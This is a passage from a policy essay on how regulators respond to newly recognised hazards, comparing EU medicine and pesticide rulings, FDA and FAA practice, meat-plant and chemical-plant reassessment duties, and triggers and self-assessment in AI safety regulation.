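In 1995 Germany asked the EU's expert committee on medicines to examine several appetite suppressants, some of them similar to amphetamine. It suspected that they caused primary pulmonary hypertension, an often fatal rise in blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The committee concluded in 1996 that the amphetamine-like drugs reduced weight by an average of 2 to 5 kilograms, that patients regained the weight when they stopped, and that the benefits still outweighed the risks if doctors prescribed the drugs more narrowly. The European Commission kept them on the market for seriously overweight patients who had not responded to dieting, and limited treatment to three months.

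Belgium reopened the matter in 1997 after reports of damaged heart valves in patients who had taken a different suppressant, fenfluramine. Some had combined it with two of the amphetamine-like drugs, amfepramone and phentermine. In May 1998 the committee's safety experts could not establish that amfepramone harmed the valves, and considered its benefits unchanged. The committee still recommended withdrawal in 1999, because it now thought an effective obesity treatment had to produce significant weight loss lasting at least a year. In March 2000 the Commission ordered national authorities to withdraw the approvals.

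The manufacturers sued and won. In *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the Court of First Instance, the lower of the EU's two main courts, held that the Commission had no power to withdraw these approvals, which national authorities had granted, and that the withdrawals would have been unlawful even if it had. The Commission had admitted that it was relying on the same data as in 1996, apart from two new studies too poor to add anything. It argued that doctors had reached a new consensus about what counted as effective. The court replied that a change in medical opinion can justify withdrawing an approval only if it is based on new data or information.

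The court still said that public health takes precedence over economic interests, and that a company cannot rely on legal certainty once new data show that its drug no longer meets the criteria. The regulator needs "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts about safety or effectiveness, but does not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty. It must produce that evidence itself. Although a company must prove its case to get an approval, the court presumed that the drug remained acceptable while the approval lasted, which was then five years. The court also favored caution about withdrawals because doctors need a range of drugs to choose from.

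The Commission might have won with a different argument. The court said that a regulator may withdraw an approval if it acknowledges in detail that granting or maintaining the approval was a mistake, but the Commission insisted that its 1996 decision had been right at the time. The court also accepted that newer alternatives could, in a suitable case, have a better balance of benefit and risk. Two newer drugs, orlistat and sibutramine, seemed to suit long-term use, but the committee had not compared them with the old drugs.

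The consensus was also weaker than the Commission claimed. The judges found that none of the guidelines supposedly expressing it made a year's weight loss the test for an already approved drug. Some passages concerned trials of new drugs, and others described the overall treatment of obesity, in which drugs supplemented other measures such as diet.

The ruling on new data has an uncertain status because the court did not need it to decide the case. The Court of Justice (2003), the EU's highest court, dismissed the Commission's appeal on the ground that the Commission had lacked the power to act. Later judges have nevertheless applied the ruling's reasoning on new data, notably in disputes over pesticides. Artegodan won the case, but the courts rejected its later claim for damages. Salvatore (2017), in *An Illegitimate Decision to Withdraw Medicinal Products from the Market*, notes that an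 unlawful withdrawal does not in itself entitle a company to compensation.

### New information on American drug labels

American drug law defines what is new more broadly, although new information usually leads to a stronger warning rather than withdrawal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug's label along with the drug, and a company normally needs permission to change it. But the company may strengthen a warning without waiting for permission if it has "newly acquired information" about a risk. FDA regulations define this as data, analyses or other information that the company has not already submitted. The definition expressly includes new analyses of old data if they reveal risks of a different type, or of greater severity or frequency, than earlier submissions did.

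The Supreme Court relied on this route in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug and some of it entered an artery. Wyeth argued that it could not have given a stronger warning because the FDA had approved the existing one. The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three and observed that later events can change the meaning of existing data. A company that receives twenty scattered reports of an injury over several decades may learn something new by putting them together.

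Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to order a label change when it and the company cannot agree on one. It first notifies the company of new safety information that belongs on the label, and the company then has 30 days to propose wording or explain why no change is needed. Under the statute, the new safety information may come from a new analysis of existing information.

The EU committee would probably have failed this test as well. It had kept the results of the old studies and asked for a larger benefit, which is closer to accepting less risk than to measuring risk in a new way. The American rules would still help a regulator that used better statistics to find a risk in data already on file.

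### Bees and the unfinished guidance

The EU approved three neonicotinoid insecticides between 2006 and 2008. Farmers often apply them to seeds, and the growing plant takes up the chemical. After misuse killed honeybee colonies in 2008 and 2009, the European Commission tightened the conditions of approval. In March 2012, *Science* published two studies of doses too small to kill bees directly. One team fitted honeybees with radio tags and found that many failed to return to the hive after exposure to thiamethoxam. The other found that bumblebee colonies exposed to imidacloprid grew more slowly and produced fewer queens.

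The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to reassess the products. In January 2013 EFSA reported high risks to bees from dust at sowing and from the nectar and pollen of some treated crops, but it lacked the data to answer many questions. In May the Commission banned most uses on around 100 crops, including maize, oilseed rape and sunflowers, except in greenhouses and for spraying after flowering. It also banned the sale of many treated seeds.

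Bayer and Syngenta, the manufacturers, objected to EFSA's method. Earlier assessors had followed a scheme published by the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organisation. In May 2012 EFSA published an opinion that the scheme did not adequately cover long-term exposure, low doses or guttation, the drops of fluid that plants exude and bees may drink. EFSA intended the opinion as groundwork for new guidance, but published that guidance only in July 2013, after the ban. The member states had still not approved it when the court heard the case in February 2017.

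The companies said that EFSA had judged their products by an unfinished method and left them no time to carry out the field studies it implied. Syngenta argued that regulators should fix the "rules of the game" in advance, because otherwise any new draft guideline would make an old file incomplete, and the Commission could use the gaps to withdraw the approval.

The General Court, formerly the Court of First Instance, rejected these arguments in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018). It found that EFSA had not applied the draft guidance but had used its own opinion, which summarised the published research, to identify risks that earlier assessors had missed. The court thought it hard to accept that methods should stay fixed as of the date of a company's application when a review might come more than ten years later.

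The law had also changed. A 2009 regulation, which applied to reviews of older approvals, required either that honeybees' exposure to a pesticide be negligible or that the pesticide have no unacceptable effects on colonies, including effects on larvae and behaviour. The court accepted that companies applying for an approval need advance notice of data requirements because they have to compile the file. But when the Commission opens a review because of new science, it would make little sense to ignore that science.

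The judges also explained that a more reliable method can produce new knowledge by making an old finding more certain, so the radio tags were enough even if they only confirmed what earlier researchers had reported. Repeating a known result does not count as new knowledge, and neither do unfounded suppositions or political considerations. The comparison is with the last official risk assessment, not with what scientists knew the day before the new study appeared. This matters because knowledge often accumulates in small steps, none of which might justify a review by itself.

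EFSA found that the doses of insecticide in the new studies were mostly higher than bees would meet in the field, and called for more research. The court still considered the studies good enough to start a review, whose purpose was to check whether the concern was justified. The companies also cited years of monitoring in which, they said, colonies near treated fields had not suffered. The court answered that such programmes had no control groups and could not separate the insecticide's effects from those of weather, altitude or neighbouring crops. It said they could reveal signs of a risk but could not prove that there was none.

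Bayer appealed, and in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021) the Court of Justice gave the Commission more freedom to open reviews, which it may do at any time and without new knowledge. To restrict or withdraw an approval, the Commission still needs new data that invalidate the earlier conclusion, and a stricter legal test is not enough by itself. The data may come from any scientific source, not only official guidance. Once the Commission has produced solid evidence of doubt, the company must show that its product meets the criteria, and it has no right to a delay while it runs new studies.

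This is hard on a company, because nobody may have asked for the missing data when it applied. The General Court acknowledged that a later deadline could have shown that some suspected risks did not exist. It accepted the Commission's choice because waiting would also have prolonged any real harm. EFSA did have longer than the three months the regulation allows. Later research did not restore the products' approvals. In May 2018 the Commission further tightened the restrictions on Bayer's two substances, and Bayer did not challenge the new limits.

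The Commission lost a similar dispute over fipronil, another insecticide it restricted in 2013 to protect bees. On the day it decided the neonicotinoid case, the General Court (2018) largely annulled the fipronil restrictions because the Commission had imposed them without first assessing their impact, not because the evidence about bees was too weak. Even when it takes precautions, the Commission must consider the consequences of acting and of not acting. This duty is much lighter than the NRC's under the backfit test, since the Commission does not have to prove that the benefits justify the costs. The judgment had little effect on farmers because BASF, the manufacturer, had decided not to renew fipronil's approval as a seed treatment, according to Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions*.

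### The 787's batteries

American aviation law gives the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) one tool for hazards it notices before approving a design and another for those it notices afterwards. If a new aircraft has an unusual feature that the ordinary standards do not adequately cover, the FAA writes *special conditions*, which are extra requirements for that design. They are meant to make the feature as safe as the ordinary standards make a conventional one, so the FAA is supposed to change the rules while keeping the same tolerance for risk.

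The FAA can issue an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order requiring operators to inspect, repair or modify aircraft already in service, or to stop flying them. It must find that a product has an unsafe condition and that the same condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. It does not have to show that the manufacturer broke a rule, so it can issue a directive even if the aircraft met the standards in force when it was approved.

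Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner. The FAA decided that its battery rules did not sufficiently address how such batteries could fail, and wrote nine special conditions, which took effect in November 2007. The second was broad enough to cover the fires that followed, as it required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

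Boeing and the FAA went wrong in deciding how to show that the battery met the condition. According to *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the battery's Japanese manufacturer tested it in November 2006 by driving a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not fail. Boeing concluded, partly from this test, that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread. In January 2007, before the special conditions were final, the FAA approved a certification plan that included no test of the worst effects of an internal short circuit. Staff from both organisations later testified that they had believed only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure.

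In 2008 RTCA, a body that writes technical standards for aviation, published DO-311, which set stricter tests for rechargeable lithium batteries. The FAA had already agreed on the 787's requirements with Boeing, and it did not reopen them to apply the new standard before certifying the aircraft in 2011.

On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, after its passengers had left. One of the battery's eight cells had short-circuited and overheated, and the failure spread to the other seven. Nine days later a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing. The FAA then grounded the 787s operated by U.S. airlines.

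Boeing had estimated that a 787 battery cell would vent, releasing hot gas or fluid, about once in 10 million flight hours, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). It happened twice before the world's 787s had flown a total of 52,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been no more than about 1 in 74,000. Two incidents would normally be a very small sample, but they were enough to discredit the estimate because it predicted that the failure would almost never happen.

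In April 2013 the FAA issued a directive allowing the aircraft to fly again once they had a modified battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke outside. Boeing drew on the DO-311 tests to check the new design. Investigators were still looking for the cause of the Boston short circuit more than a year later, but the FAA could choose a control without knowing the cause because the enclosure would contain a fire however it began. Regulators dealing with other poorly understood hazards could use the same approach.

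The investigators also studied why the 2006 test had been so reassuring. It had used a battery at an ordinary flight temperature, without the electrical connections of a real aircraft. When the NTSB repeated the nail test in March 2014 at the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70°C, all the cells failed. In another test, the NTSB kept the battery cool but connected a ground wire like the aircraft's. The failure did not spread, but so much current flowed that the wire melted through within 30 seconds. Neither test reproduced all the damage in Boston, but they show that a different test method can reveal new facts about an unchanged product.

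AIN's *U.S. Authorities Find 787's Certification Assumptions Unsound* (2013) reports that, a month after the Boston fire, the NTSB's chairman said several assumptions behind the FAA's use of the special conditions had proved wrong. The final report later blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing. AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) adds that Boeing had considered whether a failure could spread from cell to cell and ruled it out, but had not included the supporting analysis in its safety assessment. FAA engineers therefore had little to check. Even when special conditions correctly identify a new hazard, they can fail if the regulator accepts weak proof that a design meets them.

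### Who may change the tolerance

All these systems let a regulator act on new facts, but they differ more over new methods. The FDA can order a stronger warning based on a reanalysis, and the EU courts count a more reliable method as new knowledge about a pesticide. In *Artegodan*, by contrast, a new criterion for judging a drug had to be supported by new data. The FAA can use a new method to discover that an aircraft is unsafe, but a new, stricter industry test did not by itself oblige Boeing to re-examine the 787.

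A regulator has the least freedom to reopen an approval when only its tolerance for risk has changed. The EU became stricter about harm to bees, but legislators made that choice in the 2009 regulation, and the Commission still needed new data before it could restrict an approved product. The question is more open in aviation, because an "unsafe condition" has no fixed numerical threshold. The FAA could become less willing to accept a familiar risk and present that change as a finding that the aircraft is unsafe.

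It is often hard to tell a new method of assessing risk from a new tolerance for it. During the bee dispute, the former head of EFSA's pesticides unit told a British parliamentary committee that EFSA had no agreed criteria for some of the risks it was assessing. He said "What is safe?" was "not just a scientific question", so scientists had to settle the criteria with the officials who manage the risk. With the slimming pills, too, it was partly a value judgement how much weight loss, kept off for how long, would justify a small chance of a fatal illness. Two professors advising the medicines committee had said that a nearly trivial benefit could not justify any potentially important risk. The Commission presented its change of view as a scientific consensus, which may have seemed easier to defend, and lost in court when the judges looked for scientific evidence to support it.

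## The case for standards that require their own reassessment

The warehouse inspector and the distributor would have had much less to dispute if the fire code had required distributors to study their fire hazards every year, and again whenever they stored new goods or learned something new about goods they already stored. The distributor would then have had to consider the laboratory's findings on battery fires, decide whether its sprinklers were still adequate, and add controls if they weren't. The inspector would only have had to check that it did so.

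Supporters say that standards requiring their own reassessment address the main complaints about the alternatives. Firms have fair notice because they know from the start that their obligations can grow. The public can comment on the duty to reassess when the agency proposes the standard, and the agency does not need a new rule each time scientists discover something. The drawback is that firms do most of the reassessing themselves, which has proved important at American meat and chemical plants.

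### Meat plants and the 2002 order

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the US Department of Agriculture that inspects meat, issued its rule on hazard plans in 1996. *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a plant to list the hazards that are reasonably likely to occur in its process. These are hazards that a prudent plant would control because they have happened before or could reasonably happen without controls. The plant then writes down the points in production where it can prevent or reduce each hazard, the limits it must keep to at those points, how it will monitor them, and what it will do if it misses a limit.

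The plant must reassess this plan at least once a year and whenever a change could affect the hazard analysis. If the plan is no longer adequate, the plant must modify it immediately. If an unforeseen hazard arises, the plant must hold the affected product, decide whether it is fit to sell, and have a trained person determine whether the hazard belongs in the plan. FSIS may treat meat from a plant that breaks these rules as adulterated.

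In October 2002 FSIS used the duty to reassess after a change to deal with *E. coli* O157:H7, the strain it had declared an adulterant in ground beef eight years earlier. FSIS's *E. coli O157:H7 Contamination of Beef Products* (2002) presented evidence that the bacteria were far more common than previously thought. A new laboratory test, about four times as sensitive as the old one, had found them in 0.797 per cent of ground beef samples, up from 0.149 per cent. Two studies of cattle fattened for slaughter had found them in 23 and 28 per cent of faecal samples, compared with 2 to 6 per cent in earlier studies. The agency's preliminary estimate was that nearly 90 per cent of grinder loads of meat contained at least one of the organisms.

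Nothing had necessarily changed in the plants. The rule's examples of changes all concern the business, such as new raw materials, a different recipe or new customers. FSIS read "changes" to include new scientific data, which it could do because the list is expressly not exhaustive.

FSIS gave large plants until 6 December 2002 to reassess their plans, small plants until 4 February 2003 and the smallest until 7 April 2003. It invited comments but did not wait for them. The order covered every raw beef plant under federal inspection and took two to six months to apply, far less time than OSHA usually needs to make a standard.

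FSIS let the plants choose their controls, though it largely settled the result. It accepted that some would find their plans adequate, and it let grinders rely on contracts requiring their suppliers to treat the meat. But it defined an acceptable level of the bacteria as one its own test could not detect, and it warned that it would look very closely at any slaughter plant that decided it needed no treatment.

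The annual duty to reassess had worked badly before the order. Government scientists had presented much of the evidence at a public meeting in February 2000, and every plant should have reassessed its plan at least once between then and the order. FSIS believed that most had not considered the data. Inspectors had little to check, because the rule did not then require a written record. Since 2012 plants have had to record each reassessment and their reasons for changing or keeping the plan, except that they need not explain an annual reassessment that changes nothing. A plant could therefore probably still ignore new data until FSIS issued another order.

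The order seems to have had an effect. FSIS (2005) reported that 0.78 per cent of its ground beef samples tested positive in 2002, 0.30 per cent in 2003 and 0.17 per cent in 2004, and that most plants had made major changes to their operations. However, FSIS also retrained its inspectors in this period, and it had planned to start sampling plants it had exempted because they ran their own tests. If it did, more of the later samples would have come from plants that were already trying to control the bacteria, which alone could have lowered the rate. Reported illnesses from the strain, which don't depend on where FSIS took its samples, fell by 36 per cent between 2002 and 2003, although beef is not their only source.

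FSIS also had to check that the new plans were adequate. In August 2002 GAO had criticised the agency for not ensuring that plants corrected violations promptly. According to Anderson's trade report *Sixty Percent Fail E. coli Test*, which cites Reuters, 60 per cent of 35 large plants that the government checked after the order failed to meet federal requirements for controlling the bacteria. The head of FSIS called the problems "scientific and design issues" that did not directly threaten food safety. The consumer group Public Citizen thought the agency's measures did not go far enough.

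FSIS has used the same duty several times since. By 2005 investigators had linked three outbreaks to beef that processors tenderise with needles or blades, which can push bacteria from the surface into the meat. In *HACCP Plan Reassessment for Mechanically Tenderized Beef Products* (2005), FSIS asked the producers to reassess their plans, although the 2002 order had already covered them. The National Provisioner's *Assessing reassessment of HACCP plans* reports that some plants still don't reassess after such announcements, and others reassess but don't document it.

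### Chemical plants and good engineering practice

OSHA's 1992 rule for plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals sets a longer interval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires employers to have a team study each process for what could go wrong. The team must include at least one employee who has worked with that process. It must consider past incidents that could have been catastrophic, the consequences if safeguards fail, and human factors, and the employer must promptly address its recommendations. At least every five years, a team with the same qualifications must update and revalidate the study. In the meantime, the employer must consider the safety effects of any change to chemicals, equipment or procedures before making it, unless the change only replaces something with an equivalent.

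The stated purpose of the five-year review is to ensure that the study is "consistent with the current process". This wording applies more naturally to a plant that has gradually moved away from its original design than to new findings about a plant that has not changed. If researchers found that a common solvent forms explosive crystals after ten years in a tank, a careful team would take this into account, since the employer must compile information on how stable its chemicals are. But a less careful employer could argue that its old study was still valid because its process had not changed. FSIS avoided that argument in 2002 by treating the new data as a change.

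OSHA's rule also requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", which the rule does not list. These practices come mostly from codes that engineering societies and trade associations publish, so the requirement can keep up with new knowledge as those groups revise their codes. But, like industry custom in the insulation case, it is little help against a hazard that the whole industry has overlooked.

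In *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement*, Galassi (2016) explained to OSHA's regional offices how to apply the requirement. Employers choose which published practices to follow and may write their own, but OSHA expects them to add others if the ones they choose do not control every hazard in the process. If the publisher of a code makes it stricter because of a newly recognised hazard, existing plants do not have to upgrade unless the new edition is expressly retroactive. They must still determine and document that their equipment is designed, maintained, inspected, tested and operating safely, so they can't rely on the old code alone.

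In 2024 EPA, whose parallel rule protects people living near such plants, required some owners to analyse the gaps between the practices they had followed and current ones. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposes to amend this and many other parts of the rule. The agency said it wanted to remove burdens where no specific data showed that they reduced accidents. According to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), the proposal would drop the gap analysis but keep the general duty to have "up to date" safety information. In *EPA, "Common Sense" is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* (2026), Minovi, who has campaigned for stricter rules on these plants for six years, compares the process to an endless game of ping pong.

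### Naming an edition

OSHA's chemical rule also cites a specific edition of a private standard. For mixtures with no fixed boiling point, it lets employers use a result from ASTM D-86-62, the 1962 edition of a distillation test. US federal agencies can incorporate only the edition of a private standard that they have approved, so a later edition has no legal effect until the agency amends its rule. Using the 1962 edition is probably harmless here, though the boiling point helps determine whether the rule covers some storage tanks.

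Naming a fixed edition of a standard would matter more in the warehouse. Suppose the fire code required sprinklers that met the 2016 edition of a private standard, and the standard's committee added a chapter on batteries in 2025. The distributor could ignore the chapter until the city amended its code. If the code instead required "the current edition", the distributor would have to comply as soon as the committee published the chapter.

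In return, the city would give up control to a private committee that would in effect write its law, and some members might work for sprinkler makers or warehouse companies. Residents and firms would have no chance to comment to the city before a change took effect. If the committee weakened the standard, the weaker version would also become law automatically. This is a realistic worry, since Galassi asked OSHA's inspectors to report published practices that appeared to have become less protective. The distributor would also have to follow the committee's work to know what the law required. A city could avoid most of these problems by reviewing new editions on a fixed schedule and letting firms use a later edition in the meantime if it protects people at least as well.

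In a 2010 survey of American health, safety and environmental regulation, the policy researchers Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen described a more ambitious version of scheduled review, which they called *planned adaptation*. A regulator commits in advance to re-examining a rule and arranges for someone to produce the evidence that the re-examination will need. Without both steps, an agency may reach the review date with nothing new to consider, or pay for research and never act on the results.

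The US Clean Air Act comes close to this model by requiring EPA to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, with advice from a committee of independent scientists. But EPA has often missed the deadline. It set its first limits on fine particles in 1997, after the American Lung Association won a court order making it finish an overdue review. A review clause is therefore more useful if someone outside the agency can enforce it.

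The meat and chemical rules require firms to reassess their own plans, whereas planned adaptation commits the regulator to reassessing the rule. Even so, FSIS did something similar to planned adaptation in 2002. Its sampling programme and the government's research on cattle produced the new evidence, and the duty to reassess made the plants act on it.

### Triggers for AI

With AI, the obvious time to reassess a standard is when models become markedly more capable. One proposal is to name dangerous abilities in advance and require stronger safeguards when a model acquires one. Several developers have put such *capability thresholds* in their own safety frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models builds on the same idea. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the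 relevant threshold. It could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical knowledge to make biological or similar weapons. Courts set regulators a harder test, usually requiring them to show that a hazard exists.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue against using capability thresholds to decide whom a statute covers. Researchers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Worse, if finding a dangerous ability would bring a developer under regulation, the developer would have a reason not to look for one. This last objection is strong against a law that applies only to models already known to be dangerous. It is weaker if the law covers the developer anyway and requires it to run the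 tests, because failing to look would then be a breach.

Legislators have more often based thresholds on the computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure than danger. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Lawmakers amended the bill to add a minimum training cost of $100 million, because cheaper computing would have brought more ordinary models over the computation threshold as time passed. Supporters regarded that threshold as a rough proxy for the next generation of models, and no research had shown that danger began there.

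The proxy began to fail almost immediately. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason about a question before answering it. It outperformed other leading models in mathematics and coding, and it did better the longer it was allowed to think, so part of its ability came from computation after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models and would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a threshold of this kind should count failed training runs, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. They also ask how to treat a model that needed little computation to train but whose design another AI system discovered.

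The obvious remedy is to review the threshold regularly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested, recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as change the number. This would deal with a model like o1 better than raising or lowering a training-compute threshold. But the regulator would need a better metric, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say that nobody has yet found a property of models that works better as a trigger than computation.

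They propose to regulate the developer instead. For example, they suggest a law covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates because leading companies change more slowly than their models. It would also spare small firms.

Some writers compare AI developers to banks. Regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous through the manufacturer's later actions, but they supervise the whole bank because a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by mismanaging itself. An AI developer also creates risks that no test of a single model would reveal. It might let a rival steal a dangerous training method, or use a model internally without releasing it. A highly autonomous model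 that doesn't know how to make pathogens might become dangerous when combined with a weaker model that does.

Regulating the developer has a clear advantage for newly recognised hazards: if a company's duties concern everything it does at the frontier, nobody has to decide whether a new model fits an old definition before the duties apply. However, a spending threshold would miss a developer that caught up with the leaders while spending less, for example by copying their methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose regulating the developer as the only form of AI regulation, and they suggest that lawmakers could also use a model to trigger duties that cover the whole company.

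Both works also deal with how regulators would learn about new hazards, a part of planned adaptation that setting a review date does not cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation at this stage may be to reduce uncertainty about the risks. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers publish more about their models, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and that governments collect reports of harm after release. Agencies could use those reports to apply their existing powers and to find where they need new ones.

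### Firms that assess themselves

The main objection to all these schemes is that the firm decides whether it has a problem. Most meat plants overlooked published evidence even though they had a legal duty to reassess and inspectors on site. AI developers have mostly written their own commitments and can change them.

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the framework and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and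 that a single company could not meet some of the strongest security requirements alone. The new version separates what Anthropic intends to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

A company that reassesses honestly will sometimes relax a control after finding that a hazard is smaller than it thought. But Anthropic's reasons were mainly about competitors, governments and the difficulty of measurement, and it did not say that its models had turned out to be less dangerous. In terms of the disputes over medicines and pesticides, that looks more like a change in how much risk to accept than a response to new facts about the hazard. Anthropic could fairly reply that its competitors' behavior is also a fact, and that a pause makes less difference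 to total risk if nobody else joins.

In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Commitments with such exceptions are weakest under intense competition, when people would most want them to hold. Anthropic's argument about competitors, like the insulation judges' worry about rival contractors, is a better argument for a standard that binds the whole industry than for letting developers set their own.

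A government can also weaken its own standards, as EPA's proposal on chemical plants shows. But EPA had to publish its reasons and a cost estimate, hold a public hearing and accept comments, and opponents can challenge a final rule in court. A company can change a voluntary policy in a day without going through any of this.

Outside audits are another proposed remedy, and governments have begun to adopt them. Illinois has enacted annual audits of the largest AI developers starting in 2028. Audits need not be expensive, judging by EPA's figures for chemical plants. EPA estimated that its 2026 proposal would save about $235 million to $240 million a year, with at most $7.5 million of that coming from changes to outside audits. Most of the savings would come from no longer requiring plants to assess and install safer technology. But an audit is less useful if the auditor only checks that a developer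 followed its own framework, since the developer can change the framework first. Auditors also need enough access to find things the developer has missed.

Government tests and outside researchers produced the new evidence on *E. coli*, with little help from the plants. AI regulators could likewise test models themselves or pay independent laboratories to do it. When a test revealed a new danger, they could order every developer to reassess its safeguards and require written reasons from any that changed nothing. Setting a limit on a dangerous ability would be harder. FSIS could tell plants to reduce the bacteria below a level its test could detect, but Bommasani and colleagues say that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science. A government might therefore have to require tests and published results for some time before it could set a limit.

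## What evidence makes a hazard newly recognised

When government tests showed how common *E. coli* was in beef, FSIS ordered every plant to reassess without first proving that any particular plant was dangerous. An agency that relies on a general duty, or wants to tighten an existing limit, usually has to prove much more. Some laws require it to show that somebody already knew of the hazard, others that the risk is large or that the control is worth its cost, so a laboratory result that meets one requirement may not meet another.

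### Who has to have known

Under the American general duty clause, OSHA must prove that the hazard was recognised. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, its instructions to inspectors, lists three ways to do so.

The most direct way to prove that a hazard is recognised is to show that the employer knew about it. An inspector can use a company memo, a safety rule that names the hazard, injury records, an earlier inspection or a near miss that managers heard about. Workers' complaints also count if they were more than occasional offhand remarks.

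If the employer did not know of the hazard, OSHA can show that the employer's industry did. Evidence of this includes manufacturers' warnings, the industry's own studies, other firms' precautions and the industry's participation in a committee that drafted a private safety standard. Knowledge in a different industry is generally not enough. Richard Fairfax, the former enforcement director, told Safety+Health that OSHA would probably have to show that an employer belonged to a trade association before using that association's guidance against the employer.

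The third way is common sense, which OSHA reserves for flagrant cases. The manual's example is an employer who dumped bricks down an open chute into an alley 26 feet below, where people were working without any warning.

In a letter on the clause, OSHA (1979) explained that a danger nobody can see, smell, touch or hear still counts as a recognised hazard if it is widely known in the industry and employers are aware of accepted tests for it. This covers an odourless gas that the industry has long measured, but not a danger that a single laboratory has just discovered.

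Recognition therefore depends on who has heard of a hazard as well as on how good the evidence is. If the battery distributor's safety manager sends her directors the laboratory's paper on battery fires, the firm may recognise the hazard within a week of publication. A competitor that stores the same batteries in the same way may not recognise it until battery makers print a warning.

### What OSHA could not prove about MOCA

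OSHA had strong evidence of recognition in the dispute over the chemical MOCA but still lost. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Secretary of Labor v. Kastalon, Inc.*, du Pont, then the main manufacturer, packed a safe-handling booklet with every barrel. The polyurethane trade association was urging the government to regulate MOCA. George Bryan, a cancer specialist hired by the association, agreed with OSHA's expert, John Scribner, that bladder cancer in dogs strongly suggested a danger to people. Bryan added that nobody could scientifically establish a safe level of exposure to a carcinogen.

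OSHA argued that the industry had therefore recognised a hazard at any detectable level. The commission replied that recognition did not matter until OSHA had proved a significant risk at these two plants. It also refused to treat precautions as proof, since employers sometimes protect people from a chemical because nobody knows how toxic it is, and they might stop if their precautions could be used as evidence against them.

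Workers at both plants were absorbing some MOCA. To show how it would affect them, OSHA relied on a calculation by Scribner that started from du Pont's experiment on beagles. Of six dogs fed MOCA daily, one died early of another cause and the other five developed cancers of the lower urinary tract within eight or nine years. Scribner put their total dose at 14 grams per kilogram of body weight. From a study of rats, he estimated that workers took in about 3,000 times as much MOCA as appeared in their urine. A worker who excreted 50 micrograms a day, 250 days a year, would then reach the dogs' dose after 39 years. Since all five dogs had developed cancer, Scribner concluded that the worker would too.

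The commission found this estimate too speculative. The figure of 50 micrograms came from the urine of a few Conap employees on a single day, and there were no urine tests from Kastalon. Scribner, OSHA's expert, had assumed that people and dogs respond equally to the same dose. He supported this with data on workers exposed to benzidine, a related chemical, but those workers had probably been exposed to other carcinogens too. OSHA itself had rejected estimates of this kind as too uncertain in a 1980 policy on carcinogens, noting that scientists' figures for the cancer risk from saccharin differed by a factor of ten million.

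The commission also faulted Scribner, less convincingly, for ignoring a study in which du Pont found no harm among its MOCA workers. Du Pont began full production in 1962 and ended the study in 1971, and the commission itself accepted that cancer often appears 30 to 40 years after exposure. The study could hardly have found the cancers OSHA was worried about.

The commissioners also thought the decision belonged in rulemaking, because upholding the citations would in effect have set an exposure limit for the whole industry. In rulemaking, the agency may make a policy judgement about how much risk is significant, so the evidence on MOCA might have supported a rule even though it could not support a citation. This is a problem for supporters of the general duty, who value it most when there is no rule.

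In 1984 the Fifth Circuit held that OSHA need not prove a significant risk in general duty cases, but the commission later disagreed. OSHA's instructions since then have nevertheless been cautious. Atlantic Training's *OSHA memo* (2018) reports that the agency told its offices not to base a citation solely on exposure to a recognised carcinogen. The inspectors' manual calls expert testimony "crucial" for illnesses that develop slowly.

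### Benzene and the meaning of significant

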